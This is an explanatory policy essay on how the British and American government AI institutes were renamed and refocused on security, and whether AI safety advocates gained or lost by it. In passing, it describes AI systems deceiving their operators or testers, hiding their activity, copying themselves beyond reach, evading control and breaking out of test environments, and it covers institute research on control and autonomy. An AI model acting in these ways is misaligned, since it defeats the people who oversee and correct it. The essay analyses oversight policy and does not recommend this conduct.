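# Whether AI safety advocates gained or lost when government AI institutes turned to security

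## How the British and American institutes were renamed and given narrower remits

In November 2023 the British government founded the AI Safety Institute, a team of government scientists who test the most advanced AI models for dangerous abilities. The United States set up its own AI Safety Institute inside the Department of Commerce. Both governments dropped the word "safety" from the names in 2025. The British institute became the AI Security Institute (AISI) in February. The American institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June, and since autumn 2026 it has been called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

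When the governments renamed the institutes, they also described their purpose differently. British ministers spoke of national security and crime, while American officials spoke of national security, technical standards and the success of American companies. The term "security reframing" covers the whole shift from AI safety in general to risks with national security implications, including changes in name, remit (the subjects a public body is told or allowed to work on) and public justification. A government can rename an institute without changing its remit, or change the remit while staff continue to run the same tests. In the British and American cases, these changes often happened separately, though much commentary treats them as one.

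AI safety advocates and AI ethics groups both had a stake in the institutes' old remits. AI safety advocates are researchers, organisations and funders who mainly aim to prevent catastrophic harm from advanced AI. AI ethics groups are researchers and organisations mainly concerned with rights, accountability, and harms AI already causes, such as discrimination.

Catastrophic risk is the risk of mass casualties or comparable harm. It can arise through misuse, for example if a terrorist group used a model to work out how to make and spread a pathogen. It can also arise through loss of control, where AI systems act against their operators' intentions in ways people cannot reliably stop or correct. An example would be an AI agent that hid its activity from its operators and copied itself onto machines they could not reach. Structural risk is harm from the way AI changes incentives, institutions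 and the distribution of power, without any single misuse or malfunction. For example, if rival developers each cut their testing short because the others have done so, every new model is more dangerous. A hiring system that marks down women fits neither definition, because it is a present harm of the kind that ethics groups ordinarily work on.

### What the institutes were founded to do

Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, announced the British institute at the Royal Society on 26 October 2023. In *Prime Minister's speech on AI* (2023), he promised that it would examine every kind of risk, from "social harms like bias and misinformation" to the gravest dangers. He counted the loss of human control among the gravest, but said people did not need to worry about it yet. He also said that developers have an incentive to compete to build the best models fastest, which is a structural risk, though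 he did not call it one. He concluded that developers should not assess their own work.

The institute grew out of the Frontier AI Taskforce, a unit that had spent four months building a testing team inside government, according to the UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*, the press release of 2 November 2023. Its founding paper, the UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), set out four areas for early model evaluations, that is, tests of what a model can do or tends to do, before or after its release:

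- abilities that would help a malicious user, such as skill in cybercrime, chemistry, biology or mass disinformation;
- effects on society, including privacy harms, manipulation, biased outputs, systemic discrimination and damage to democracy;
- the strength of a model's safeguards, and how determined attackers get round them;
- loss of control, including a model's ability to deceive its operators, replicate itself or adapt to human attempts to intervene.

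The original remit therefore covered bias, within one of its four evaluation areas. It also covered security: "Both AI safety and security are in scope," the UK government wrote. Structural risk was less clearly included. Michelle Donelan, the minister responsible, warned in the foreword that AI could concentrate unaccountable power in a few hands, but the paper gave that danger no evaluation area of its own, and only the item on democracy comes close to covering it.

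The institute had no power to compel anyone, and companies were to share information voluntarily. The UK government said the institute was not a regulator, would not certify any system as safe, and would take no responsibility for decisions to release a model. Sunak had defended this restraint on principle, asking how ministers could write laws for something they did not yet fully understand.

The American institute came out of President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI. Its purpose was to develop tests and guidelines for "trustworthy" AI, according to Biometric Update's *As Trump's AI deregulation, job cuts sink in, industry gets spooked*. It sits within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the part of the Commerce Department that develops measurement methods and technical standards. Nextgov's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute* reports that Elizabeth Kelly,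 its first director, described a programme to reduce the risks of models and watermark content so that people could tell synthetic material from real. The institute was not a regulator either. OpenAI and Anthropic let it evaluate their models by agreement, and an Associated Press report, ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), describes the Biden-era arrangement as voluntary.

### The British renaming, February 2025

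Labour had replaced Sunak's Conservatives in government by the time the institute was renamed. Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, announced the new name at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025. In a press release that day, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, the UK government linked the name to chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. It also announced a criminal misuse team to work with the Home Office (the interior ministry) and a partnership with the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory. The sentence that drew most attention said the institute "will not focus on bias or freedom of speech".

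Ten days later, Kyle explained the change to Parliament in two texts with the same date but different wording. In the written statement *AI Security Institute* (2025), he presented the new name as a better label for "the priorities they have always focussed on" and wrote that the team's work "doesn't centre on freedom of speech, or deciding what counts as bias and ...". In a letter to Chi Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons science committee, Kyle (2025) used the future tense, writing that the institute "will not focus on issues such as bias or freedom of speech". His department would deal with those issues through the Fairness Innovation Challenge, which supports remedies for bias and discrimination, and through its work on AI assurance, which is meant to ensure that the economy adopts AI safely and responsibly.

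The claim about the past is defensible, because the founding paper listed bias as only one item in one of four areas. But the paper also promised evaluations of bias, and Sunak had put it first when he listed the harms the institute would explore. The claim about the future changes the remit by moving a subject the institute had undertaken to test into other parts of the department. Kyle did not ban work on bias, since "will not focus on" leaves room for incidental work. He also left it unclear whether the institute would still cover the rest of the old societal area, since neither text mentions privacy, manipulation or trust in institutions.

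Loss of control remained in the British institute's remit, although the press release does not mention it. That omission probably explains why Meyer (2025), in *U.K. drops AI safety focus and signs up Anthropic*, judged that the institute no longer appeared to be looking at AI running amok. *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference* contradicts that reading. In the speech, Kyle said that the institute's scientists "want to understand how AI could undermine human control" and that losing control of advanced systems "would be catastrophic". In both texts of 24 February, he also cited the International AI Safety Report, an expert review led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, for the possibility that risks will come from the models themselves as well as from people who misuse them.

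The official texts are less clear about whether the work changed. In the press release, Kyle said that it "won't change", and Ian Hogarth, the institute's chair, said the institute had focused on security from the start. But Meyer reported that the institute had worked on AI's potential to manipulate public opinion and to reinforce social biases when used in transport or the emergency services, and had invited grant applications on those topics. If that work ended, a smaller part of the programme did change, while the larger parts (weapons, cyber-attacks, safeguards and control) appear in the texts of both 2023 and 2025.

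The renaming gave the institute no new powers. Kyle told the Munich audience that the institute's testing was "not a barrier to market access". But he did instruct it to take a leading role in testing open and closed models from any country, a few weeks after the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised the industry.

### The American renaming, June 2025

In Washington, the wording of the remit changed before the name did. NIST runs a research consortium alongside the institute, through which companies, universities and other organisations contribute to methods of measuring AI. In early March 2025, six weeks into President Trump's second term, it sent members a revised agreement. According to *Under Trump, AI Scientists Are Told to Remove ‘Ideological Bias’*, a Wired report reposted by EMEA Tribune, the new terms dropped "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from the skills NIST expected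 of members. They also dropped the development of tools for authenticating content, tracking its origin and labelling synthetic material, which had been close to Kelly's stated aims. The agreement instead asked members to prioritise "reducing ideological bias, to enable human flourishing and economic competitiveness".

The same edit removed words that both safety advocates and ethics groups relied on. The word "bias" remained, but the administration was using it to mean political slant in AI systems. Biometric Update described the episode more strongly, as an instruction to partner scientists to remove all references to safety and fairness from their objectives. Wired's account supports a narrower claim, that the conditions for outside participants changed. It is evidence of a change in the remit, but provides little evidence about what research then stopped.

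On 29 May 2025, Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* reported that officials planned to use that name, which would have kept the word "safety", and that an early draft of the press release left the institute's responsibilities largely unchanged. Five days later Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, announced a different name. In the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), he complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security" and promised that innovators "will no longer be limited by these standards".

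The complaint fits the institute badly, because the institute had never been able to limit anyone. The duties printed beneath it are also much less of a break than the rhetoric. Lutnick's department gave the renamed center six:

- to write guidelines for measuring and improving the security of AI systems, and help industry develop voluntary standards;
- to make voluntary agreements with developers and lead unclassified evaluations of abilities that may threaten national security;
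- to assess American and adversary systems, the adoption of foreign AI and the state of international competition;
- to look for security flaws and foreign influence in adversaries' systems, including backdoors (hidden ways in) and other covert behaviour;
- to work with the defence, energy and homeland security departments and the intelligence agencies on methods and tests;
- to represent American interests abroad against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" and secure American dominance of international AI standards.

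The first two duties continue the institute's work under Biden. The third and fourth direct its testing at rivals, in practice mostly China. Nextgov identified the last duty as a new international focus; the old institute had used its foreign contacts to talk with allies about a level playing field for companies.

The American list is vaguer than Kyle's texts about what it leaves out. It omits bias without explicitly excluding it. It also omits loss of control, a difference between the two governments that matters to safety advocates. The department told the center to concentrate on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". The words "such as" leave the list open, but an official who wanted to treat loss of control as speculation could cite the word "demonstrable". An official who wanted to study it could answer that a model that deceives its testers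 has demonstrated the risk.

### The consortium's new name and the institute's third, 2026

The consortium kept "safety" in its title for almost a year longer than the institute did. NIST renamed it the NIST AI Consortium on 29 May 2026 and said it would focus on AI measurement, innovation and adoption, including promoting American-made systems. The change followed a recommendation in the administration's 2025 AI Action Plan, according to FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members*. Membership had grown to about 280 organisations, but the practical effect of the change is hard to judge because, as FedScoop noted, NIST had never published records of the consortium's meetings, goals or accomplishments.

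The titles of NIST's six new task groups can be misleading. The group called Bias Effects and Notable Generative AI Limitations covers misinformation, leaks of sensitive information, faulty reasoning and vulnerability to attack, rather than the fairness work its title suggests. NIST runs it with IARPA, the research agency of the American intelligence services, so that analysts can use language models with confidence. Three more groups cover testing and evaluation methods and standard forms for documenting AI systems, and a fifth covers tools for assessing AI's risks and impacts. NIST is restarting the sixth, on chemical and biological security, from the old consortium. The consortium's work on that subject had lapsed even though the government had included it in the institute's duties since June 2025.

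NIST wrote in its *AI Consortium FAQs*, published in July 2026, that much of the earlier work would continue and that activity should resume in earnest in August. The amended agreement allows members to describe their participation in public only in set wording, and NIST asks them to submit opinion articles for clearance.

The American institute's third name, unlike its second, came from a change in terminology across the executive branch. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) of 29 September announced an executive order replacing the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". Giella (2026) reported in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* that the order defines super intelligence as whatever existing federal law calls artificial intelligence, which covers any machine-based system that makes predictions or recommendations. Most people in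 the industry use "superintelligence" to mean a hypothetical intellect beyond human abilities. The institute had replaced the name Center for AI Standards and Innovation with its present one by 8 November, when the Associated Press reported that it had used the earlier name "until recently".

This renaming did not change the center's remit. On its page for the *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, NIST lists the same six duties as in June 2025, including the three demonstrable risks, with "SI" in place of "AI" and "NIST staff" in place of a couple of references to a particular NIST laboratory. The same page also has an assessment of a Chinese model under the old initials, CAISI. The center has since begun issuing guidance that uses the new term. NIST announced that one draft, *Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift*, is open for public comment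 until February 2027. "Uplift" is the evaluators' term for the extra ability a model gives its user.

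## The arguments for gain and for loss, and what each predicts

The British institute kept most of its duties when it changed its name, so people who wanted to prevent catastrophe could read the change in opposite ways. On 14 February 2025, the journalist Shakeel Hashim welcomed "a refocus on catastrophic and existential risks" in *The AI Security era has begun*, an issue of the weekly AI policy newsletter Transformer. The same day, the Center for AI Policy, a Washington group that campaigned against catastrophic risk, saw a "potentially dangerous narrowing of focus" in *AI Safety Is Becoming AI Security*.

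### First reactions

Brad Carson, president of the nonprofit Americans for Responsible Innovation, cared little about the label. When Britain renamed its institute, he said that "the work needs to go on" (MacKenzie, *UK Renames AI Institute Following Paris Summit*). When the United States followed in June, he welcomed the survival of the institute's "core mission under a new name" and credited support from both parties (MacKenzie, *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*). He worried about whether lawmakers would give the center enough resources and authority. Whitford (2025), in *New US AI center reflects change in branding, not role*, also expected the work to stay much the same, and attributed the new name to Republicans' dislike of the word "safety", which they equated with burdensome regulation.

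Ian Hogarth, who as chair of the British institute had a strong incentive to stress continuity, went beyond his official statement in a comment printed by Transformer, promising to keep taking seriously the problem of "maintaining oversight and control of AGI-like systems". (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can.) The Center for AI Policy's staff seem to have missed this. They wrote that the institute would now study only harms with "a clear perpetrator", which they compared to vetting a pilot without checking the plane. Their description is wrong about the British remit, which still included loss of control, but it fits the American one better.

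British groups that work on present harms objected at once. In The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*, Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a London research body, pointed to scandals over biased systems in Australia, the Netherlands and Britain, and predicted that neglecting such harms could turn the public against AI. Andrew Dudfield of the fact-checking organisation Full Fact called the change "another disappointing downgrade of ethical considerations" and feared that the largest internet platforms would end up deciding what data trains AI models. Both men criticised the government rather than safety advocates.

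Other responses were harder to classify as seeing a gain or a loss. Heidy Khlaaf (2025), chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, partly welcomed the change. She hoped the institute would investigate flaws in the models that armed forces were starting to use, but warned against superficial scrutiny "under the banner of security" that would clear those models before they were ready. Bhatti made the opposite complaint in *UK AISI Rebrand Highlights a Missed Chance to Champion Global AI Solutions*. Her think tank, the Center for Data Innovation, wanted an institute that spread good practice in using AI, and thought the government was still too attached to "narrow AI risk".

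A month after the American renaming, Paulo Carvão, a former IBM executive at the Harvard Kennedy School, and two co-authors published the most developed criticism of it, *Renaming the US AI Safety Institute Is About Priorities, Not Semantics* (Carvão, Yashiro and Jeloka, 2025). They saw a turn towards "accelerationism", the view that speed and competitiveness should come first. They granted that a security focus is "well documented and measurable", but called it "potentially narrow".

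### How much dropping bias could free

The focus argument is that an institute that stops working on bias can move the staff and money to more serious risks. Hashim implies this with the word "refocus", and British ministers also promised a clearer focus. The gain is limited by how much staff and money the bias work was using.

Suppose an institute spends 5 of every 100 dollars on bias. If it drops that work and keeps its whole budget, spending on everything else rises from 95 to 100 dollars, or about 5.3%. In general, dropping a share *b* of the budget raises the rest by *b*/(1 − *b*), so a 25% increase would require dropping a 20% share. The 5% is an assumption for illustration, not an estimate. The American institute had about 30 employees in January 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *Role of AI Safety Institute Uncertain After Trump Repeals EO* (2025), so 5% of its staff would have been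 about one and a half people.

Even that figure is an upper limit, because the freed people may go elsewhere, such as to the new British criminal misuse team or to the American center's new work on adversaries' systems. One of the British team's subjects is child sexual abuse, which is a terrible crime but not a catastrophic risk. By Kyle's official account, the British institute's new name merely described the priorities the team had always had. If so, dropping bias freed almost nothing.

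A narrower focus might still help in ways that the budget does not show, because managers have fewer subjects to oversee and intelligence agencies may share more with a body that resembles them. The argument therefore predicts a visible shift of teams, staff and publications towards weapons, cyber-attacks and loss of control. It fails if the proportions stay the same, or if the freed staff and money go to work on crime and foreign models instead. Growth in the total budget would not confirm it, since dropping a subject does not bring in more money.

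### Survival

Because there is so little to gain from focus, the case that safety advocates gained has to rest mainly on the claim that an institute with no culturally contested subjects in its remit can keep its support and funding when power changes hands. Hashim presented this as a lesson of the previous year. He argued that tying AI ethics to safety had made progress on safety harder, because Republicans would sink a whole package over one part of it. He called ethics and bias very important but "politically intractable in the near future".

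Dean Ball, then a research fellow at George Mason University's Mercatus Center, had come to a similar conclusion before Trump took office. Bloomberg Government's *Government AI Hub With Bipartisan Backers Braces for Trump* (2024) quotes a blog post in which he wrote that many Republicans saw the safety movement as "a progressive cultural cause" or as more censorship by big technology companies. He added that a Republican administration would permit "focused work on major AI risks" in a way that a Democratic one did not. Ball later spent five months in the White House as the main staff writer of the AI Action Plan, according to the podcast 80,000 Hours.

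Some evidence suggests that hostility was directed at particular subjects. On 7 March 2025 the conservative legal group Alliance Defending Freedom (2025) asked the American institute for records containing "misinformation", "disinformation", "malinformation", "harmful bias", any word beginning with "homogeniz", or "bias" in the same paragraph as a reference to AI. None of the search terms concerned weapons, cyber-attacks or loss of control.

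On the other hand, the institute already had supporters in both parties under its old name and remit. In December 2024 the Republican senator Mike Rounds praised NIST as an efficient supplier of technical services to the whole government, and the Democrat Martin Heinrich saw relative consensus in the Senate that its role was important. Groups representing Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic were pressing Congress to make the institute permanent. But supportive senators cannot easily stop an administration from dismissing staff, and Ted Cruz, the incoming chair of the Senate commerce committee, was a vocal critic of Biden's executive order on AI.

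The argument is different for Britain, because Hashim read the renaming there mainly as an attempt to please Trump. If he was right, the change did more to protect the institute's dealings with the US government, and with the American companies that let it test their models, than to protect its budget.

The survival argument predicts that the renamed center will keep its money and legal standing when the party in power changes, that Republicans who disliked "safety" will sponsor or vote for it, and that its critics will stop talking about censorship. The argument would be weaker if the center lost staff and money anyway, or if comparable bodies that kept "safety" in their names did just as well. Australia has such a body, the AI Safety Institute, although Australian politics differs enough to make the comparison loose. Transformer's *AI populism's safety problem* noted that Anthropic agreed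 to work with the institute in 2026.

### The price of lost allies

The coalition argument predicts that if safety advocates accept or applaud the removal of ethics from the institutes' work, ethics groups may oppose them in the next fight, or simply stay away. Safety advocates had received such help in February 2025, when reports of mass dismissals at NIST appeared. Meyer (2025), in *AI safety advocates slam Trump administration’s reported targeting of standards agency*, reports that Alexandra Reeve Givens, head of the digital-rights group Center for Democracy and Technology, defended the American institute alongside Carson and Jason Green-Lowe of the Center for AI Policy. Givens said that abolishing it would do nothing for the competitiveness of American companies. Her statement to the magazine shows that the institute had defenders outside the catastrophic-risk community, though it may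 not have changed anyone's mind.

Carvão and colleagues offer a rough measure of that reserve. They analysed the 10,068 public comments that the administration received on its AI Action Plan and found that nearly 94% of civil society respondents stressed the public interest, responsible AI and safety. They contrast this with the 41% of submissions from large technology companies that favoured acceleration, though most of the companies' submissions did not. The measure is rough because people who answer a consultation are unlike the general public, and because agreeing with a principle is much easier than defending an institute.

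Alliances can also have drawbacks for safety advocates. By 2026 Hashim judged safety concerns "a very junior partner" in the American coalition against AI. He quoted the analyst Anton Leicht, who warned that environmental and labour groups have "bigger lobbies and bigger constituencies" and will win when aims conflict. Yet Hashim also thought safety advocates might make no progress without a durable coalition covering both catastrophic and near-term risks. This was a shift from his relief at the separation a year earlier.

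If the coalition argument is right, we should find that ethics groups stopped endorsing, testifying for or collaborating on proposals about catastrophic risk after the renamings, and that they cited the separation as a reason. Continued cooperation would count against the argument, as would evidence that the two communities had hardly cooperated before.

The budget example can be extended to weigh survival against lost allies. Take as the unit one year of the institute's work on risks other than bias, under the old remit. Let *p* be the chance that the government abolishes the institute if it keeps that remit, and *q* the chance after the security reframing. Let *L* be the value of the help that ethics groups withdraw elsewhere, for instance on legislation, whether or not the institute survives. Keeping the old remit is then worth 1 − *p*, and changing it is worth (100/95)(1 − *q*) − *L*.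 Safety advocates break even when

*L* = (100/95)(1 − *q*) − (1 − *p*).

The table gives this break-even value of *L* as a percentage of the institute's yearly work. If the lost help was worth more than the figure shown, the reframing was a net loss.

| Chance of abolition under the old remit | Reframing removes the danger | Reframing halves it | Reframing leaves it unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5.3% | 5.3% | 5.3% |
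| 10% | 15.3% | 10.0% | 4.7% |
| 30% | 35.3% | 19.5% | 3.7% |
| 50% | 55.3% | 28.9% | 2.6% |

Someone who thinks the institute had a one-in-ten chance of being abolished, and that the new remit halved that chance, should regret the change if the lost allies were worth more than a tenth of the institute's work. If the new remit did not make the institute more likely to survive, even a small loss of allies outweighs the gain.

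The institute's chance of survival also depends on the allies, who defend it as well as helping elsewhere. Suppose the reframing cuts the danger to the institute from 30% to 15% by removing the cultural objection, but losing some defenders raises it to 20%. The break-even value then falls from 19.5% to 14.2%. Advocates who think mainly about Republican hostility will tend to overlook this effect.

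### Unwatched risks and rivalry with China

According to the monitoring argument, if both institutes define their work by threats to national security, it may be nobody's job to watch structural risk. Of the early critics, Birtwistle came closest to making this argument, in a fuller statement carried by UKAuthority, when he spoke of the need to understand AI's effects "on inequalities, on jobs and on the environment". Edits to the British institute's website, which Politico spotted and Transformer quoted, also lend it some support. They replaced "societal impacts" with "societal resilience" as a reason for evaluating models, and removed references to "unequal outcomes", "harming individual welfare" and "public accountability".

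The institute's founding paper also barely covered structural risk, which weakens this argument. The reframing may have ended the chance that the institute would take up the subject later, but that is a smaller loss than the end of existing work. If the argument is right, no public body has the job of studying races between developers or the concentration of power, and governments publish little on either. The argument fails if another department or regulator took up the subject, or if the British institute covers it under "resilience".

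According to the rivalry argument, a government that justifies AI testing by national security will come to use the tests against foreign competitors, chiefly China, and go easy on its own companies. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) describes the mechanism. Policymakers who equate AI leadership with national security create "a nearly irresistible argument against meaningful regulation", because they turn a choice with several reasonable answers into a question of national survival. The paper draws on companies' submissions to the AI Action Plan, such as Amazon's claim that "technological dynamism and open markets" best served both economic and security interests. The submissions are good evidence of how companies argue, but companies would have had reason to argue that way whatever the institute was called.

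A June 2025 essay in Tech Policy Press accused the renamed American center of seeking "capture" instead of collaboration, though it conceded that the old institute had also served American dominance. Safety advocates had appealed to national rivalry too, as when Carson called the threatened cuts at NIST "a gift to China". Such appeals may be part of why the center still exists, in which case the survival argument and the rivalry argument could both be right.

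The Center for AI Policy pointed out that Chinese has one word, *ānquán*, for both safety and security, so the new British name should matter little in Beijing. Any damage to cooperation would have to come from what the institutes do. The rivalry argument predicts that they will publish harsher evaluations of Chinese models than of American ones, that their findings can be used to sell American systems, and that technical contact with China will decline. Equally tough published tests of American models would be evidence against this argument.

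### The threatened layoffs and the missing comparison

All these predictions compare the institutes with what they would have been under their old names and remits. Nobody can observe that, and the events of February 2025 show how hard it is to guess.

On the first day of the Trump administration, the federal personnel office suggested that agencies consider firing probationary employees, mostly recent hires, who are easier to dismiss than other civil servants. Virtually everyone at the American institute was on probation, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *On the US AI Safety Institute* (2025). Hashim was optimistic on 14 February because Scale AI, a company with ties to the new administration, had just agreed to become an outside evaluator for the institute. Five days later, Axios' *NIST prepares to cut AI Safety Institute, CHIPS staff* (2025) reported that NIST was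 preparing to cut 497 people and described the institute as "gutted". Bloomberg Government's *Trump Team Plans Mass Firings at Key Agency for AI and Chips* (2025) reported that some employees had already received verbal notice, though officials had not settled the final number. On 20 February, Axios (2025) could not tell whether the administration objected to the institute's subject or found new staff the easiest to fire.

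The cuts on 3 March were far smaller. Axios (2025) reported the next day that NIST had dismissed 73 probationary employees, 42 of them in the offices that run the semiconductor programme, but no technical staff. By 6 March the personnel office had amended its memo to say that it was not directing agencies to fire probationary staff.

The American institute kept "safety" in its name for three more months, so the later change of name cannot explain why it escaped the dismissals. A change of remit might have helped, since NIST revised its consortium agreement at about the same time, but nothing in the reporting connects that revision to the institute's escape. A simpler explanation is that NIST spared technical staff everywhere, and the amended memo may then have eased the pressure for further dismissals. The name that Axios reported in late May still included "safety", which also suggests that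 the institute could have survived with the word in its name.

None of this refutes the survival argument. The threat to the American institute had passed once but could have returned, and officials who expected to remake the institute had less reason to close it. Pressure to rename it also predated Trump's return to office. In late 2024, Representative Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced a bill to call it the Center for AI Advancement and Reliability. The institute may never have been likely to keep its name and remit through 2025.

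Other changes also make the comparison harder. Both countries had new governments, and the American institute lost its first director in February. AI was also improving quickly. In his letter to Parliament's science committee, Kyle cited a clear upward trend over eighteen months in the abilities most relevant to national security. Given that trend, the institutes would probably have done more testing for cyber-attacks even without the new names. It helps to look for changes that began with the renaming rather than the election, and to compare Britain, which explicitly ruled out a focus on bias, with the United States, which did not. These comparisons are crude, but an argument that fails all of them is weak.

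### What would count as a gain

Safety advocates could agree on every fact and still disagree about whether they gained, because they want different things from an institute. Those who most fear engineered pathogens will count better biological evaluations as a gain even if other work shrinks. Those who fear loss of control will care whether the institutes still study it, and will worry more about the American remit than the British one. Those who think competition between developers drives every other danger may see a well-funded and respected security institute as a loss if it helps its government race.

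Advocates also differ over how an institute should reduce risk. Some want the law to require testing before release, and they will judge the reframing by whether it made such a law more likely. In February 2025 Kyle told The Times that Labour still intended to make this testing compulsory, Transformer reported. Geoffrey Irving, the British institute's departing chief scientist, focuses instead on influence, and by that standard an institute can do well without legal powers. In *Reflections on AISI* he stresses access to senior decision-makers and cases where technical research informed policy, and he hopes for work on both current and future risks.

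Safety researchers may also gain money, jobs and access while the chance of catastrophe stays the same. For example, an institute can find a dangerous ability in an AI model and report it promptly, and ministers can still do nothing. Budgets, staff numbers and published evaluations are easy to count, but they measure how well the field is doing, and whether anyone is safer has to be judged separately.

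## The British institute's record on catastrophic risk since 2025

Britain is the better place to test the focus argument because ministers there said explicitly that the institute would not focus on bias. If the argument is right, the institute's work should have shifted after February 2025 towards catastrophic risk rather than ordinary crime. The institute did grow and kept publishing about loss of control, but it is much harder to show that dropping bias contributed to either.

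### Money, staff and access to models

By the middle of 2026, the AI Security Institute reported funding of £66 million per financial year, with long-term commitments, and more than 100 technical staff. It also had priority use of public computing resources worth over £1.5 billion. DSIT (2026), the institute's parent department for science and technology, wrote in its annual report that the institute had "grown to" that number of staff. The report covers the year to March 2026, the first full financial year under the new name, but DSIT did not say how much of the growth happened that year.

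Dropping work on bias could explain only a little of this. If that work took up 5% of the institute's resources, the share assumed earlier for illustration, dropping it would free £3.3 million a year from a budget of £66 million, and five people from a technical staff of 100. Any large expansion must have come from new money and new recruits. More money may follow, since the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) announced another £500 million from the Budget for testing frontier AI, AI-powered cyber defences and the protection of schools, hospitals and councils. That money also covers ordinary cyber defence, so the institute's share could be small.

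Access to unreleased models probably matters more than money, because a developer can still act on a test that the institute runs before release. Companies gave that access voluntarily under the institute's old name and have done so under the new one. DSIT reported that the institute had tested more than 30 advanced models and had access agreements with the major developers. According to techUK's *UK AI Security Institute releases inaugural Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025), those evaluations go back to November 2023, so the total combines fifteen months under the old name with most of a year under the new one and does not help much in comparing the two periods.

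Some evidence suggests that the institute's access to AI models stayed good or improved. In June 2026 a minister told the House of Lords that the institute was "one of only a handful of organisations" to have Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models before release, according to the transcript in Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

Three months later the access stopped. On 22 September Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Kelly (2026), citing Politico, reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* that the White House had asked both companies to keep the models from the British institute until American agencies had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, and a senior American official defended it, saying "they're American companies". It was the second time in a month that Anthropic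 had not submitted a model. On 12 October The Straits Times reported in *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026) that the administration had changed its mind. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, put the interruption at 17 days.

Hashim had read the British renaming as an attempt to please Trump. If so, it did not fully protect the institute, since an American security office wanted to inspect the models before an ally did and made no exception for an institute with "security" in its name. But the administration backed down within three weeks, which is consistent with the institute being a well-placed partner. None of these accounts gives the institute's name or remit as a reason for the request or the reversal, so the episode is weak evidence either way.

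### Crime, hostile actors and loss of control

When Kyle explained the new name to Parliament, every example he gave was of a person using AI to do harm. A critic could reasonably fear that an institute focused on such cases would lose interest in AI systems that cause harm nobody intends.

If that happened, the criminal misuse team is the likeliest place to look. The February 2025 announcement, reprinted in ADS Group's *UK AI Security Institute established*, described the team and a closer partnership with the national security community as "the next stage" of the institute's work. Yet crime in general is missing from the seven examples of research areas that the institute gave in 2026:

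- cyber misuse, or how far AI can assist with attacks;
- safeguards against misuse;
- alignment, or how reliably AI systems behave as intended;
- control, or how to oversee systems that are somewhat misaligned;
- autonomy;
- human influence, meaning the use of AI to change people's views;
- the resilience of society as AI spreads.

Loss of control is clearly still part of the institute's programme, since the list includes alignment, control and autonomy, which all concern it. Under autonomy, the institute asks whether AI systems can conduct their own AI research, copy themselves, manipulate people and evade attempts to control them. This wording is close to that of the 2023 founding paper. The list gives no staff numbers and omits chemistry and biology, which the institute does test, so the criminal misuse team may still be large and busy.

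The grants are less informative. The institute's first fund under its new name offered £5 million in grants of up to £200,000. In SC Magazine UK's *Government Offers AI Development Research Fund*, Ian Hogarth, the institute's chair, listed "human oversight over autonomous systems" among the fund's purposes, alongside resistance to misuse and strengthening society against new threats. By 2026 the institute was offering more than £15 million in grants for research into solutions, but it did not divide that sum by subject, so it is unclear how much went to alignment and how much to stopping criminals.

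Ministers and officials tended to emphasise misuse when they described the institute's work. The AI Security Institute's main publication of 2025 was the *Frontier AI Trends Report*, its first public analysis of how the abilities of leading models had changed. DSIT told Parliament that the report reviewed areas "including cyber, chemistry and biology", where the usual worry is a malicious user. The word "including" means the list may be incomplete, so the summary is better evidence of what officials wanted to highlight than of what the report contained.

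In March 2026, a written question in Parliament raised AI's ability to evade human control and the tendency of models to take misaligned actions. The junior technology minister's answer, *Artificial Intelligence* (Narayan, 2026), pointed to the "large number of AI model vulnerabilities" that the institute had found. A vulnerability is usually a weakness that an attacker can exploit, which is a different problem from a model acting against its own operator.

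In May 2026 the AI Security Institute published a report on whether AI systems will become harder to oversee, and how that could happen. Six months later it published *Technical primer*, on the use of AI to build AI. AI agents at the leading companies already write code, repair research infrastructure and run experiments, while people still set the priorities and judge the results. If AI systems took over the whole process, each generation would build the next without human help, which researchers call recursive self-improvement. The institute wrote that nobody knows how far or how fast this will go, and that progress could slow down as well as speed up.

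The primer also connects the two halves of the remit. Faster AI research could bring forward the abilities needed for cyber-attacks and biological misuse, and it could also outpace people's ability to measure risks and test safeguards. For researchers who see the problem this way, work on hostile actors overlaps a good deal with work on loss of control, so a focus on "security" displaces less of the latter.

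### How fast the length of cyber tasks was doubling

The institute's cyber measurements show the same overlap. Researchers estimate how long human experts would need for each task, then find the longest tasks a model can complete reliably. They call that length the model's time horizon. In May 2026 the AI Security Institute described such figures as inexact predictors, because AI struggles with some tasks that people do quickly and has little trouble with others that people find hard. It used them anyway because they offer a measure of autonomy. That makes them relevant to loss of control, since an AI agent would need many of the same skills to break out of a test environment as a criminal needs to break into a company.

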